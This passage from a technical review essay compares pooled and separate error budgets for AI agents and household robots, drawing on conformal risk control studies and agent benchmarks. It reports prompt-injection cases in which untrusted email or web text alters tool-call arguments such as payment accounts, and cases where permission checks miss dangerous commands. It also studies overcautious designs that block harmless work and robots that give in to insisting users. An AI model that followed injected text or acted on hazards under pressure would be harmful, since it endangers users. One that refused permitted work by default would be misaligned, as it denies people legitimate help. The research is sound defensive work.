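Staged cases are easier to get in large numbers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor replaced one permission request in each of 1,053 test sessions with a clearly dangerous command. The automatic check blocked 937, or 89%. A thousand cases are plenty for calibrating a 1% limit, but the guarantee would apply only to dangers that resemble the staged ones. A clearly dangerous command is probably easier to recognise than a borderline one. Anthropic similarly warns that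 the check's 7% miss rate on a set of artificial attacks in another test isn't its miss rate on real traffic.

Engineers who stage hazards in a kitchen have the same difficulty. They can put a steel bowl beside a microwave 99 times in an afternoon, but the limit they get from those trials may not hold for a ceramic bowl with a metallic glaze.

### Separate limits for the parts of a tool call

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compared pooled and separate limits for software agents. These agents act through tool calls, which are commands with named arguments, such as the account and amount of a payment. Text from an untrusted email or webpage may reasonably shape the body of a message the agent writes, but it should never change the account that receives a payment.

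Rahman and colleagues give each argument a role, such as target (where the action is directed), credential, command or content. They count a violation when untrusted text changes an argument against the user's wishes and the system allows the changed argument. A detector scores each argument by how much more it resembles the untrusted text than the user's request, and the system allows the argument if its score is below a threshold.

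Their first proposition applies the α/p inequality to roles. Targets made up about 12% of the arguments in their data, so a 1% limit on the average violation rate could allow violations in about 8% of targets. They also prove that the α/p bound is tight.

The second proposition explains why better use of the same pooled data can't solve the problem. Two hypothetical collections of tool calls illustrate this. Each call has ten arguments, one of which is a payment account. Tampering always changes only the account in the first collection and only the message in the second. The detector's scores are distributed identically in both, and each tampered call that gets through adds one violation in ten arguments to the average. A system calibrated only on these scores and averages must therefore behave the same way in both collections. To limit account violations to 1% in the first, it has to hold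 the average to 0.1%, and it must accept the drawbacks of that strictness in the second too, where no account is ever changed. Rahman and colleagues call this the "price of coarseness".

Their alternative uses conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that bounds the average of a chosen loss. For each role, it picks the most permissive threshold that satisfies

(violations allowed in calibration + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the role's budget

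where n is the number of calibration arguments with that role. Even with no violations, the left side is 1/(n + 1), so no role can have a smaller budget than that. Targets had between 145 and 531 calibration arguments per model, enough for a 1% budget.

Each model had between 0 and 22 credential arguments, and the smallest budget these could support averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. Rahman and colleagues therefore combined credentials with targets and commands in one high-risk group, which could support a 1% limit. They observed no credential violations, but the guarantee covers only the group's average. If credentials made up 5% of the group, a 1% limit on the group would still permit violations in 20% of them. Credentials, the rarest role, are therefore back in a pooled budget, though they now share it only with other dangerous roles. Even with all models combined,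 there were about 91 credential arguments, and roughly 300 are needed to be 95% confident of a 1% limit.

### Results on two benchmarks

The experiments used recorded runs of six models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two tests of agents that read untrusted text. AgentDojo covers banking, office work, Slack and travel. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a pooled budget of 10% let through violations in 10.5% of targets, while separate limits let through none. On InjecAgent with GPT-4o-mini, the pooled method allowed every attacked target, even though its overall violation rate was 2.9%, well within the 10% budget.

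These comparisons give separate limits an advantage, because high-risk roles had budgets of 1% or 2% while the pooled method had 10%. A fairer test calibrated four single-threshold methods to a 1% limit on targets, including versions that gave risky arguments more weight. Each exceeded the limit on at least one model, and the worst reached 21.2%. Separate thresholds stayed between 0.0% and 0.3%.

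Rahman and colleagues then tested whether thresholds chosen under one set of conditions would hold under eight others, with new attacks or different models. To isolate the cause of any improvement, they independently varied whether each role had its own threshold and whether the thresholds included the conformal correction for limited data. A condition passed if violations affected no more than 2% of targets.

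| Thresholds, unchanged under new conditions | Conditions within budget | Worst violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| One, without conformal correction | 65.6% | 2.9% |
| One, with conformal correction | 57.5% | 5.2% |
| One per role, without conformal correction | 100% | 0.0% |
| One per role, with conformal correction | 100% | 0.0% |

The whole improvement here comes from the separation by role. The conformal correction helped only when the thresholds were recalibrated on data from the new conditions. In that case, it raised the share within budget from 89.4% to 97.5% for separate thresholds. In another test, on sets of tools absent from calibration, separate calibrated thresholds stayed within budget in all 24 conditions, while the pooled method did so in 12. The formal guarantee doesn't cover new conditions, so these are observed results.

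The protection made agents less useful. When the system rejected every flagged call, agents completed 9.9% of their tasks with separate limits, compared with 27.4% under the pooled method and 35.1% with no defence. Separate limits also interfered with 30.6% of harmless arguments, against 16.4% for the pooled method. Violations were close to zero against budgets of 1% or 2%, so some of the lost usefulness came from being stricter than the budgets required. Restoring a flagged argument to a trusted value instead of rejecting the call recovered much of the loss, raising task success to 25.2% with separate limits and 35.0% with the pooled method. A kitchen robot would similarly swap the metal bowl for a ceramic one instead of refusing to heat the soup.

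The task-success figures are estimates because Rahman and colleagues replayed recorded runs, so the agents couldn't respond to a block. A live agent might find another way to finish the task, or might try something worse. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, recordings made without blocking aren't always enough to determine the true trade-off between safety and usefulness. The models are also old, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the strongest, and newer ones may resist more attacks on their own. The guarantees cover only individual arguments, not whether an agent chooses the wrong tool, leaves out a necessary action or does things in the wrong order. A call with several risky arguments also has several chances to go wrong.

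### From argument types to hazards

Rahman and colleagues separated types of argument rather than hazards and misreadings, so applying their results to a robot that faces both is an inference. The inequality still applies, since it holds for any group of cases. But other evidence is needed to tell whether separate limits would work as well for physical hazards.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, calibrated warning systems for drivers and for a robot that grasps objects, using only cases that had turned out to be unsafe. The driver system predicts how close other cars will come and warns when that distance falls below a threshold, which is set so that the system misses no more than a chosen share of dangerous situations. Thirty dangerous cases were enough for a 5% limit. The limit held in their experiments, and in many setups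 fewer than 1% of safe situations set off an alarm. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses the same approach for a robot handling a bottle, with a threshold calibrated on runs that ended in a spill. These projects show that a separate hazard limit can work, but neither involved ambiguous instructions, so they don't show how it would interact with a limit on misreadings.

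Luo and colleagues also point out that missed warnings may be correlated even with a guarantee of this kind. This matters little to a driver who will face at most one collision, but a company with thousands of cars could see many failures at once. A manufacturer of household robots would face the same risk.

One obstacle is recognising which cases belong in the hazard group. Arguments in a tool call are labelled, so software can tell an account from a message, but a kitchen has no such labels. When Rahman and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the roles, violations among targets rose to 1.9%, and at 30% they rose to 4.5%. Separate limits still did better than a single threshold, which reached 4.1% and 9.7%. Luo and colleagues avoid the labelling problem during use by applying the hazard threshold to every situation, but a poor danger score then produces more false alarms. Ray derives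 a similar guarantee for software agents and warns that a system may satisfy it by blocking everything. Rahman and colleagues' system came close to this when they removed the signal their detector relied on most. Recalibrated limits still held, but the system interfered with 84% of harmless arguments.

The groups also have to be narrow. Rahman and colleagues' limit for targets covers all targets, whether or not they were attacked. This made little difference in their data, because attacks affected 85% to 94% of targets. A robot designer who copied the method might put every task involving the stove in one group, which would make it easy to collect 99 cases. But most stove tasks are safe, and if only 5% were dangerous, a 1% error limit for the group would permit errors in 20% of the dangerous tasks. To limit errors on hazards, the designer has to calibrate on hazardous cases, as Luo and colleagues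 did.

Hazards and misreadings also overlap. In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, Claude Code's check had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't permit the agent to overwrite the work's history. This kind of misreading causes harm, so a designer who divides the budget has to decide which limit it counts against. Counting it as a hazard is safer, but then the hazard cases must include vague permissions as well as dangerous commands.

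A separate budget for hazards also needs a different definition of error. KnowNo counts an error only when the correct option is missing from the set, so calibrating it separately on hazard tasks would not keep the metal bowl out. A stricter limit on those tasks would make the robot offer the bowl more often where it is dangerous. Luo and colleagues count an unsafe situation without a warning as the error, so a stricter limit in their system produces more warnings.

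## Giving each risk its own share

A designer who gives a robot "one error budget" of 5% may mean a pooled average, which the robot can use up on any mixture of errors, or a total divided into separate limits, such as 0.1% for hazards and 4.9% for misreadings. In 1,000 tasks, both versions allow about 50 errors, but the divided budget allows only one hazard error on average.

### Adding up the limits

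The division rests on Boole's inequality: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances. For a hazard error H and a misreading M,

P(H or M) = P(H) + P(M) − P(H and M) ≤ P(H) + P(M)

Adding the two chances counts tasks with both errors twice, so the total may be too high but is never too low. A designer who holds hazard errors to 0.1% and misreadings to 4.9% therefore knows that at most 5% of tasks have either error, even without knowing whether the two tend to occur together.

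The bound is exact if the two errors never occur in the same task. If they overlap, fewer than 5% of tasks fail and part of the budget goes unused. The amount depends on the split:

| How the errors coincide | Total with 0.1% and 4.9% | Total with 2.5% and 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 5% |
| Only by chance | 4.995% | 4.94% |
| As often as possible | 4.9% | 2.5% |

With the uneven split, overlap wastes at most a tenth of a percentage point, which hardly matters. It can waste far more when the budget is divided into many small shares. If a designer divides 5% equally among 100 moments of a movement, and one slip causes a failure at all 100, the true failure rate is 0.05%.

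A share is still a fraction of all tasks, so the α/p inequality applies to it too. If 3% of tasks involve a hazard, a 0.1% share permits errors in up to 3.3% of those tasks.

### Moving risk to where it is useful

Engineers who plan routes for aircraft and robots have long divided budgets this way. They use chance constraints, which require a plan to satisfy a condition with at least a chosen probability. Staying clear of a storm is a separate condition at every moment of a flight, and Boole's inequality lets a planner replace one limit on risk for the whole flight with a small limit at each moment. Methods from 2006 gave every moment an equal share of the risk. Ono, Williams and Blackmore criticise this as too cautious in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014). Ono and Williams had already proposed in 2008 that the planner choose the shares, which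 they call risk allocation.

Suppose a flight has ten steps and a total risk limit of 1%, and only two steps pass near a storm. Equal shares allow a 0.1% risk at each step. If the aircraft's deviations follow a normal distribution, its planned path must stay 3.09 standard deviations from the storm. A planner could instead allow 0.45% at each of the two risky steps and 0.0125% at each of the other eight. The total is still 1%, but the planned path can pass 2.61 standard deviations from the storm, a margin about 16% smaller. The other eight steps need a wider margin than before, but they are in open sky, where there is room for it.

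In one of Ono and colleagues' examples, a passenger flies from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts by way of a scenic area. The chance of missing any of these goals must stay below 1%, and the chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone below 0.0001%. Each condition counts toward only one limit, so the planner can shift storm risk from one moment to another, but it can't accept more storm risk to reach the scenic area.

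Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, give the planner more freedom. Their simulated vehicle has to stay inside one region and outside an obstacle. At every step, it plans ten steps ahead, chooses one of 125 rules for correcting its course, and divides a shared risk budget of 15% between the two conditions in any proportion. The planner's objective also includes a weight that penalizes risk. With a weight of 1, the vehicle took short paths close to the obstacle, and with a weight of 10 it made a wider detour. The calculation is also practical. With an obstacle present, the fastest version took 0.35 seconds per decision, compared with 224 seconds for trying every rule in turn.

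This freedom does no harm if crossing the boundary is as bad as hitting the obstacle. It would be dangerous between hazards and misreadings, because an optimiser that minimises inconvenience would tend to loosen the hazard limit. Suppose both kinds of error follow the same normal distribution. Raising the hazard limit from 0.1% to 1% allows ten times as many hazard errors and cuts the required margin from 3.09 to 2.33 standard deviations. To keep the total at 5%, the optimiser only has to lower the misreading limit from 4.9% to 4%, which raises that margin from 1.65 to 1.75.

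Ono and colleagues' arrangement prevents this trade because it lets the optimiser move risk within each limit but not between limits. A designer could also let the optimiser reduce the hazard share but never raise it above 0.1%.

### Limiting misreadings and questions

KnowNo's calibration sets how often the robot misses the user's intent, but not how many questions it asks. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) limits both. The robot predicts several possible intentions, plans an action for each and keeps the actions whose confidence reaches a threshold. If two intentions lead to the same action, the robot adds their confidences and doesn't need to ask which one the person had in mind.

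Engineers adjust the threshold and the "temperature", which controls how widely the model spreads its confidence across options. Lidard and colleagues used 400 labelled cases to test every combination of 2,000 thresholds and five temperatures against both limits, and kept only those that passed. With 99% confidence, every combination they kept will meet both limits in new cases from the same source. The method also assumes that the person's intention is on a finite list and that the person can explain it when asked.

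In one simulation, a robot car and a human driver had to cross a room through five hallways, each one car wide, and the robot didn't know which hallway the driver had chosen. With a 15% limit on missed intent, the new method succeeded in 86% of runs with a help rate of 27%, compared with 87% and 58% for KnowNo. The reduction in help was smaller when a real robot arm sorted household objects. The new method needed help in 87% of tasks and KnowNo in 98%, with success rates of 76% and 75%. In a second simulation, Lidard and colleagues report 86% success with a help rate of zero, although a robot that never asked for help succeeded only 61% of the time. Those figures are hard to reconcile, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

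Boole's inequality applies again when a task has several steps. After a wrong action, the robot is in a situation that the calibration cases didn't cover, so the limit on questions may no longer hold. The guaranteed maximum help rate is therefore the sum of the limits on missed intent and on questions. If the limit on missed intent is 15%, a designer who wants to guarantee questions in at most 30% of tasks has to set the limit on questions to 15% during calibration.

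Neither limit concerns hazards, but the method accepts any number of limits, so a designer could add one that does. A strict hazard limit would be hard to certify because it requires many test cases. Even if the robot makes no hazard errors in 400 cases, the test can't certify a limit below about 1.1% with 99% confidence. A 0.1% limit would take at least 4,603 cases without a hazard error.

### Filters in a fixed order

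*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a sequence of filters that check a language model's answers. Each filter has a score and a threshold, and the first one whose score exceeds its threshold determines the response, such as refusing or adding a warning. A kitchen robot could first check for danger and refuse if it finds any, then check for ambiguity and ask the user if the request is unclear.

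Each filter has its own budget, but the budget caps the cost of the filter's responses, not the errors it misses:

average of (cost of response j, counted only when filter j is the first to respond) ≤ budget j

If every refusal counts as 1 against the budget, a budget of 2% lets the danger filter refuse 2% of tasks. The algorithm chooses the strictest threshold within that limit. This reverses the usual meaning of an error budget. A designer who enters 0.1% for hazards, hoping for a very safe robot, lets it refuse only one task in a thousand. If 30 of those thousand tasks are dangerous, at least 29 will get past the danger filter.

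A looser first filter passes more cases to the second, so MultiRisk sets the thresholds in order. A simple version adjusts each threshold until the calibration data meet its budget, but this doesn't guarantee that new cases will meet it. The full version adds one imaginary case with the highest possible loss, as conformal risk control does for a single limit. When it sets a later threshold, it also treats the earlier ones as slightly looser than they are, to allow for error in estimating them. The guarantee holds only if losses are bounded, new cases resemble the calibration cases, and the loosest thresholds can meet the budgets.

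Only one filter responds to each case, so the responses never overlap and Boole's inequality is exact. Budgets of 2% for refusals and 20% for questions add up to interruptions in at most 22% of tasks. Because the filters run in order, adding one at the end leaves the earlier thresholds unchanged. A designer can therefore put the danger check first and add limits for convenience later without weakening the danger check.

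Joshi and colleagues tested MultiRisk on questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for studying the conflict between helpfulness and safety. They used 500 cases for calibration and 500 for testing. Alpaca-7B, a small, older model, wrote the answers. The first filter screened for violent crime, weapons and self-harm, the second for non-violent crime, defamation and privacy violations, and the third for signs that the model was uncertain. All three triggered the same refusal, which was penalized according to how unhelpful another model judged it to be.

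Joshi and colleagues varied each budget from 10% to 50% of the maximum cost, and the measured costs stayed close to the budgets. MultiRisk aims to minimize the unhelpfulness of the answers it lets through, and it did this better than a general method called Learn then Test. That method corrects for testing many thresholds by dividing the permitted chance of a false result equally among the tests, an application of Boole's inequality. The experiment measured helpfulness and the cost of refusals, so it doesn't show how much harmful text got through.

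### Handing over to a cautious model

In *Conformal Arbitrage*, Overman and Bayati (2025) put a calibrated limit on one risk and then pursue the other goal as far as that limit allows. A "Primary" model scores the options for usefulness, and the system keeps every option within λ of the top score. If only one remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a more cautious "Guardian", either a model or a person, chooses from the shortlist.

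Suppose the Primary scores the bowls by what the user seems to want and gives metal 0.70, ceramic 0.50 and plastic 0.30. With λ at 0.15, only metal makes the shortlist and the robot uses it. With λ at 0.25, ceramic also makes the shortlist and a competent Guardian picks it.

To calibrate λ, engineers calculate the loss in each past case by subtracting the Guardian's highest score for any shortlisted option from its highest score for any option. They then choose the smallest λ that keeps the average loss within the limit, using the conformal risk control formula that Rahman and colleagues apply to each role.

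Overman and Bayati tried this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The Primary was OpenAI's cheap GPT-4.1 nano (55.9% correct), and the Guardian was the larger GPT-4.1 (83.3%). With 400 calibration questions and a limit of 10 percentage points on the loss of accuracy, the combination scored 76.6% and used the Guardian for 62% of questions. It beat a router that chose between the models at random for the same cost at every limit except the loosest, 25 points.

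They also used 3,552 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts for which the more helpful of two answers was also the more harmful. The Primary scored answers on helpfulness alone, and the Guardian was a rule that picked the answer human annotators had labelled less severe. Average excess harm stayed within each of the six budgets they tried. The Guardian's rule guaranteed that it was right in this test, but a robot's hazard detector would have no such guarantee.

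The loss compares the shortlist with the option the Guardian scores highest, so it can't reveal the Guardian's mistakes. If the Guardian mistakes a steel bowl for a ceramic one and scores it highest, a shortlist containing only that bowl has zero loss. When every option is dangerous, a shortlist containing the least bad one also has zero loss. The Guardian can also choose only from the Primary's shortlist. When Overman and Bayati let it choose from all the options on TruthfulQA, accuracy rose by a few points and cost rose by about 10%.

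### When the limits conflict

The more limits a designer sets, the more likely it is that no system can meet them all. Suppose a robot picks the right bowl 60% of the time without help. Each question prevents at most one mistake, so the robot has to ask in at least 35% of tasks to reduce misreadings to 5%. If the designer also wants it to ask in fewer than 10% of tasks, no calibration can meet both limits.

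Lidard and colleagues' method detects such a conflict before the robot goes into use, because no combination of settings passes both tests. In the hallway simulation, the number of valid combinations shrank to zero as the researchers tightened the two limits together. The designer then has no guarantee and must loosen a limit, collect more data or find a better model. With two stronger prediction models, the help rate in that simulation fell from 27% to 4% and then to zero, without any loss of success.

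In MultiRisk, a conflict is easier to miss. If no threshold meets a filter's budget, the algorithm uses the loosest one available. It returns only the thresholds, so the designer has to check separately whether they meet the budgets. With 500 calibration cases and a refusal cost of 1, the smallest budget it can meet is 1/501, or about 0.2%. A designer who enters 0.1% for the danger filter therefore gets the loosest threshold. If the permitted range extends to the highest possible danger score, that filter will never block anything.

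Conformal Arbitrage errs towards caution instead. With a large enough λ, the Guardian receives every option and the loss is zero, so the method can meet any limit if it has enough calibration cases. The conflict then creates extra work for the Guardian. On TruthfulQA, tightening the limit from 25% to 5% raised the Guardian's share of questions from 28% to 79%. That may be acceptable if the Guardian is a model, but a person might start approving requests without reading them, and the method doesn't limit their workload.

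A route planner detects a conflict when it finds no plan that satisfies every constraint, which can happen mid-journey. Barbosa and Löfberg don't address whether a vehicle with a valid plan now will still have one at the next step, so a real vehicle would need a fallback, such as stopping where it is safe.

Designers can avoid some conflicts by requiring less. Ovalle, Mazzadi and colleagues (2025), in *Event Constrained Programming*, note that planners usually require all conditions to hold together, which is the strictest way to combine them. Their method also lets conditions be joined with "or", so that a distribution network, for example, could satisfy only some of its customers. A robot's designer might require that, in 95% of tasks, nothing dangerous happens and the robot either picks the right bowl or asks. But a single 5% allowance would then cover the whole combination, and hazards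 could use all of it. Designers can safely use "or" to trade misreadings against questions only if hazards keep a separate limit, and when limits conflict, they should relax the one on questions first.

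## Putting a price on each error

Separate limits control how often each kind of error happens, but they don't specify how serious one error is compared with another. Assigning a penalty to each error does, and this is the best argument for handling ambiguity and danger together. Derner's CATWAY, in which the robot takes the action with the lowest expected penalty, is the most complete version of this idea.

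### Four conditions and three actions

CATWAY assumes that every instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. A clear instruction has one admissible reading, and the robot is able and allowed to carry it out. An infeasible one needs an object, place or ability that the robot lacks, such as a glass bowl in a kitchen without one. An unsafe one breaks a safety rule or comes from someone with no authority to give it. The robot should execute clear instructions, ask about ambiguous ones and refuse the rest. Derner assigns a loss to each combination of action and condition:

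| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers express an operator's preferences, not measured harm. They make executing an unsafe instruction as bad as asking 20 needless questions or refusing five clear instructions. With p for the estimated probability of each condition, the expected losses are:

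- Execute: 5p(ambiguous) + 3p(infeasible) + 20p(unsafe)
- Ask: p(clear) + p(infeasible) + 2p(unsafe)
- Refuse: 4p(clear) + 3p(ambiguous)

Executing costs less than asking when

p(clear) > 5p(ambiguous) + 2p(infeasible) + 18p(unsafe)

The 18 is the loss for executing an unsafe instruction minus the loss for asking about it. Whenever this condition holds, executing also has a lower expected loss than refusing. The robot refuses when 4p(infeasible) + 5p(unsafe) is more than 3, and asks in all other cases.

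Two sets of probabilities show how close the decision can be:

| Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe | Loss if it executes | Loss if it asks | Loss if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | **0.65** | 0.97 | 3.87 |
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.10 | **0.98** | 3.78 |

The robot executes the first instruction and asks about the second. It would execute the second too if it faced only the 6% chance of ambiguity or only the 4% chance of danger, but it asks because the two doubts add up. A design that checks each doubt against its own limit would execute the second instruction without asking.

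The losses assigned to each error also set an implicit limit on hazard. Since p(clear) can't exceed 1 − p(unsafe), the robot never executes an instruction whose probability of being unsafe is 1/19 (5.3%) or more. Raising the loss for unsafe execution from 20 to 100 lowers this limit to about 1%. The robot then asks more questions, but it doesn't refuse more often, because the refusal rule compares refusing with asking and so stays the same.

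### Where the probabilities come from

CATWAY prompts a language model ten times to pick the condition that describes an instruction, then once more to rate the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. Derner fitted a logistic regression on 432 labelled household instructions to convert the votes and ratings into four probabilities.

The ratings matter because the ten votes are often unanimous. Depending on the model, all ten agreed on 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions. Derner also tried a version that uses only the votes and reserves a little probability for conditions that receive no votes. With Google's Gemma 4 and no reasoning step, ten votes for "clear" left about 3.8% for each of the other three conditions. Weighted by 5, 2 and 18, these add up to 0.95, more than the 0.89 left for "clear", so the robot asked. It did this for every unanimous vote and never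 executed a clear instruction in any test. Reserving 3.4% instead of 3.8% would have let it act. Most of the 0.95 comes from the weight on danger, so in a shared calculation that weight can stop a robot from following harmless instructions.

### What the tests found

Derner tested three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step, for six configurations in total. Derner fitted CATWAY on household instructions, then tested it unchanged on 441 new household instructions and 181 instructions for two other robots, an assembly arm and a delivery robot. The tests included 142 unsafe instructions, so the six configurations made 852 decisions on unsafe instructions. One alternative to CATWAY was a direct prompt that told the model to answer "execute", "ask" or "refuse", and another prompt also listed the losses.

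| Method | Mean loss, household | Mean loss, other robots | Unsafe instructions executed, out of 852 | Clear household instructions executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0 | 72% |
| Conformal set of conditions | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0 | 86% |
| Prompt that lists the losses | 0.573 | 0.173 | 5 | 91% |
| Direct prompt | 0.827 | 0.308 | 1 | 92% |

CATWAY refused 849 of the 852 unsafe instructions immediately and asked about the other three. For a single configuration, executing none of 142 unsafe instructions is compatible with a true execution rate of up to 2.1% at 95% confidence. If 3% of a robot's tasks were hazardous, a 2.1% rate would mean about six harmful executions in 10,000 tasks.

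CATWAY's lower loss is weak evidence that it avoids hazards better. The direct prompt's only unsafe execution involved one of the other robots. On household instructions, neither method executed anything unsafe, so the whole gap between CATWAY's loss of 0.277 and the direct prompt's 0.827 must come from other mistakes, such as acting on ambiguous or infeasible requests. CATWAY reduced those mistakes partly by being more cautious, which is why it executed only 72% of the clear household instructions.

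Derner also added a separate cap on danger, which blocked execution whenever p(unsafe) exceeded a threshold chosen to let through at most 2% of the unsafe calibration instructions. The cap changed the mean loss by no more than 0.004, and the number of unsafe executions stayed at zero. This doesn't establish that the unified design can do without a separate hazard limit, because the cap relied on the same estimate of danger as the prices, which already imposed a limit of 5.3%. An unsafe instruction wrongly rated as safe would pass both limits. Derner tried an independent rule checker only with a simpler agent, so the results don't show what one would add to CATWAY.

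The conformal method also reached zero unsafe executions, without using prices. It applies KnowNo's calibration to the four conditions instead of to candidate actions, with an error budget of 15%. The robot executes if only "clear" remains in the prediction set, refuses if nothing but "infeasible" or "unsafe" remains, and otherwise asks. Its household loss was higher than CATWAY's, but its loss on the other robots was almost identical. Unlike KnowNo, the conformal method can refuse, and that may matter more for safety than the choice between prices and an error budget.

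The unsafe instructions were probably too easy to reveal differences between the methods. The models read written descriptions of each scene, including its safety rules, so they never had to recognise a metal bowl in a photograph, and no robot carried out any of the plans. Derner selected CATWAY from 120 variants using only calibration data, but defined those variants and the selection rule after seeing test results. The size of CATWAY's advantage therefore needs to be confirmed on new instructions.

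### How seldom planners hold back

Even the direct prompt told the model it could ask or refuse. Without that reminder, models usually act. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboAbstention, a benchmark of 6,069 instructions paired with photographs from robot datasets. The robot should abstain from all of them. Some refer to "the wooden block" when there are several, and others are impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup.

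The standard prompt told models to describe what they would do to complete the task. The best of the six main models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of the instructions, and Google's specialised robotics model on 16.5%. Together, the six models held back in 41.3% of cases where the requested object was missing but only 2.6% where several objects fitted the description. GPT-5.4 guessed in all 420 of those ambiguous cases. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.4 Mini, which held back on 14.2% of instructions with no reasoning and 9.8% at the highest setting. These models are no longer the newest, but the pattern suggests that a designer can't count on a planner to ask without being prompted.

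On a subset of 1,000 instructions, Yeke and colleagues raised the robotics model's rate from 18.2% to 93.6% by explaining in the prompt when to abstain and giving examples. However, the benchmark contains no instructions that the robot should carry out, so a robot that refused every request would score 100%. The higher rate therefore doesn't show whether the robot would still heat the soup.

The benchmark also counts asking and refusing as the same outcome, "Abstain". Under Derner's penalties, asking about an ambiguous instruction adds no loss, while refusing it adds 3. A robot that refused all 420 requests with several matching objects would get a perfect benchmark score in that category, but its total loss would be 1,260. Yeke and colleagues left harmful instructions out of the benchmark. If a safety test used the same scoring, a robot that asked "Shall I really microwave the metal bowl?"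 would score as well as one that refused, even if it went on to microwave the bowl after the user said yes.

### Asking for information and asking for permission

Derner tested what happens after the robot asks the user to clarify. A scripted user answered each question. If the instruction was ambiguous, the user said which reading was right. For every other instruction, the user replied, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." As with the metal bowl, that answer settles what the user wants but not whether it is safe.

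CATWAY then re-estimates the probabilities from the instruction and the reply, and chooses between executing and refusing. This second choice is more permissive than the first. If the instruction must be either clear or unsafe, executing has a lower expected loss than refusing whenever p(unsafe) is below 1/6 (16.7%), whereas the first decision allowed execution only below 5.3%.

Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance that an instruction is clear and a 10% chance that it is unsafe. It asks first, because 18 × 0.10 is 1.80, well above 0.90. The user insists, so the robot can no longer ask, but its estimate doesn't change. It executes the instruction, because executing has an expected loss of 2.0 and refusing has one of 3.6.

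In Derner's test, CATWAY refused all three unsafe instructions it had asked about. Three cases are weak evidence of how well it resists pressure, since a robot that gave in 63% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all three. With the prompt that listed the losses, the robot asked about five unsafe instructions and executed one of them after the user insisted.

The prices contain an assumption about this risk. A question costs 1, and executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, so a loss of 2 for asking about an unsafe instruction implies that the robot will obey an insisting user one time in 20. Other assumptions change the thresholds for instructions that are either clear or unsafe:

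| How often the robot obeys an insisting user | Loss for asking about an unsafe instruction | Executes if p(unsafe) is below | Refuses if p(unsafe) is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 5.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 time in 20 | 2 | 5.3% | 60.0% |
| Half the time | 11 | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| Always | 21 | 16.7% | 16.7% |

As the robot becomes easier to pressure, it refuses sooner, which makes sense. But it also executes at higher levels of danger without asking. If it always gives in, asking a question offers no protection to justify the penalty for asking. The arithmetic is correct for these penalties, but few designers would want a robot to accept more danger because it is easier to pressure. A fixed limit on p(unsafe) would prevent this, provided it also applied after the user's reply.

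Some questions do reduce danger. If the robot asks whether the label on the plastic bowl says "microwave-safe", the user can supply a fact the robot lacks. A question can also settle who has authority. When a visitor tells a factory robot to speed up, a supervisor's approval may make the order legitimate, but the visitor's insistence doesn't.

### Harms that should have no price

Any finite penalty for a harm lets enough convenience outweigh it. If unsafe execution has a loss of 20 and a needless question has a loss of 1, a robot that executes one unsafe instruction but avoids 21 needless questions has a lower total loss. If that instruction burns down the neighbours' flat, they gain nothing from the saved questions. Anthropic's hard constraints for Claude reflect a similar concern.

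The scheme also gives very different harms the same penalty. Derner's household safety rules cover injuries, fires and damage to property, so breaking a vase is penalised as heavily as starting a fire. Misreading an ambiguous instruction carries a penalty of 5 even if the choice is between a harmless vial and a lethal one. A surgical robot with a 15% chance of facing such an ambiguity, and no other doubts, would go ahead, because 0.85 is greater than 5 × 0.15. A designer could add a separate condition for ambiguities with a deadly reading, but would then need labelled examples of that condition.

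The main reply to this objection is that any robot that acts accepts some risk, and a designer who wants almost none can set a very high penalty. If unsafe execution carries a penalty of u, the robot can execute only when p(unsafe) is below 1/(u − 1). A penalty of 1,000 sets the limit at about 0.1%, and a penalty of a million sets it at about one in a million, which is close to a ban in practice.

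A high price works like a ban only if the probabilities are right. If the robot misidentifies the steel bowl as ceramic and estimates the danger at 0.01%, a price of 1,000 adds only 0.1 to the expected loss of executing, and the robot starts the microwave. If the robot instead overestimates danger, so that its estimate never falls below 0.2%, the same price leads it to ask about every instruction, however harmless. An infinite price would always have this effect, because logistic regression never gives a probability of exactly zero. The 432 calibration instructions, 95 of them unsafe, are also too few to show whether an estimate of 0.01% is accurate.

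In Derner's results, raising the penalty for unsafe execution from 20 to 100 increased CATWAY's mean loss on TRUST-NAV, a test of smart-home navigation instructions, from 0.120 to 0.178. TRUST-NAV contains no unsafe instructions, so the extra questions CATWAY asked prevented no harm.

A ban on metal bowls would fail in the same way if it relied on the same incorrect camera reading. It would need another source of information, such as a metal detector, to catch the error. But a ban does stop the robot from accepting a hazard it has recognised for the sake of convenience. Finite penalties can't guarantee this, including when robots learn from them.

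### Gates that set refusal apart

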